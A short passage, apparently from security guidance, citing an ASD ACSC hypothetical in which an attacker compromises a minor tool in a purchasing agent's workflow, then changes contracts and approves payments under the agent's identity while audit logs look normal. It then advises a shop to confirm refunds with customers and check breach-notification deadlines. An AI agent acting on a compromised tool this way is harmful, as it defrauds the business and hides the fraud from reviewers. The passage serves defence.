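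A normal-looking log does not prove that an action was legitimate. In another hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity, and the audit logs appear legitimate. The shop should therefore ask some of the customers whether they requested their refunds. If the review shows that personal data left the system, the shop may also have a legal duty to notify the people affected and the regulator. The deadlines for notification can be short, so somebody should check them on Thursday, without waiting for the review.
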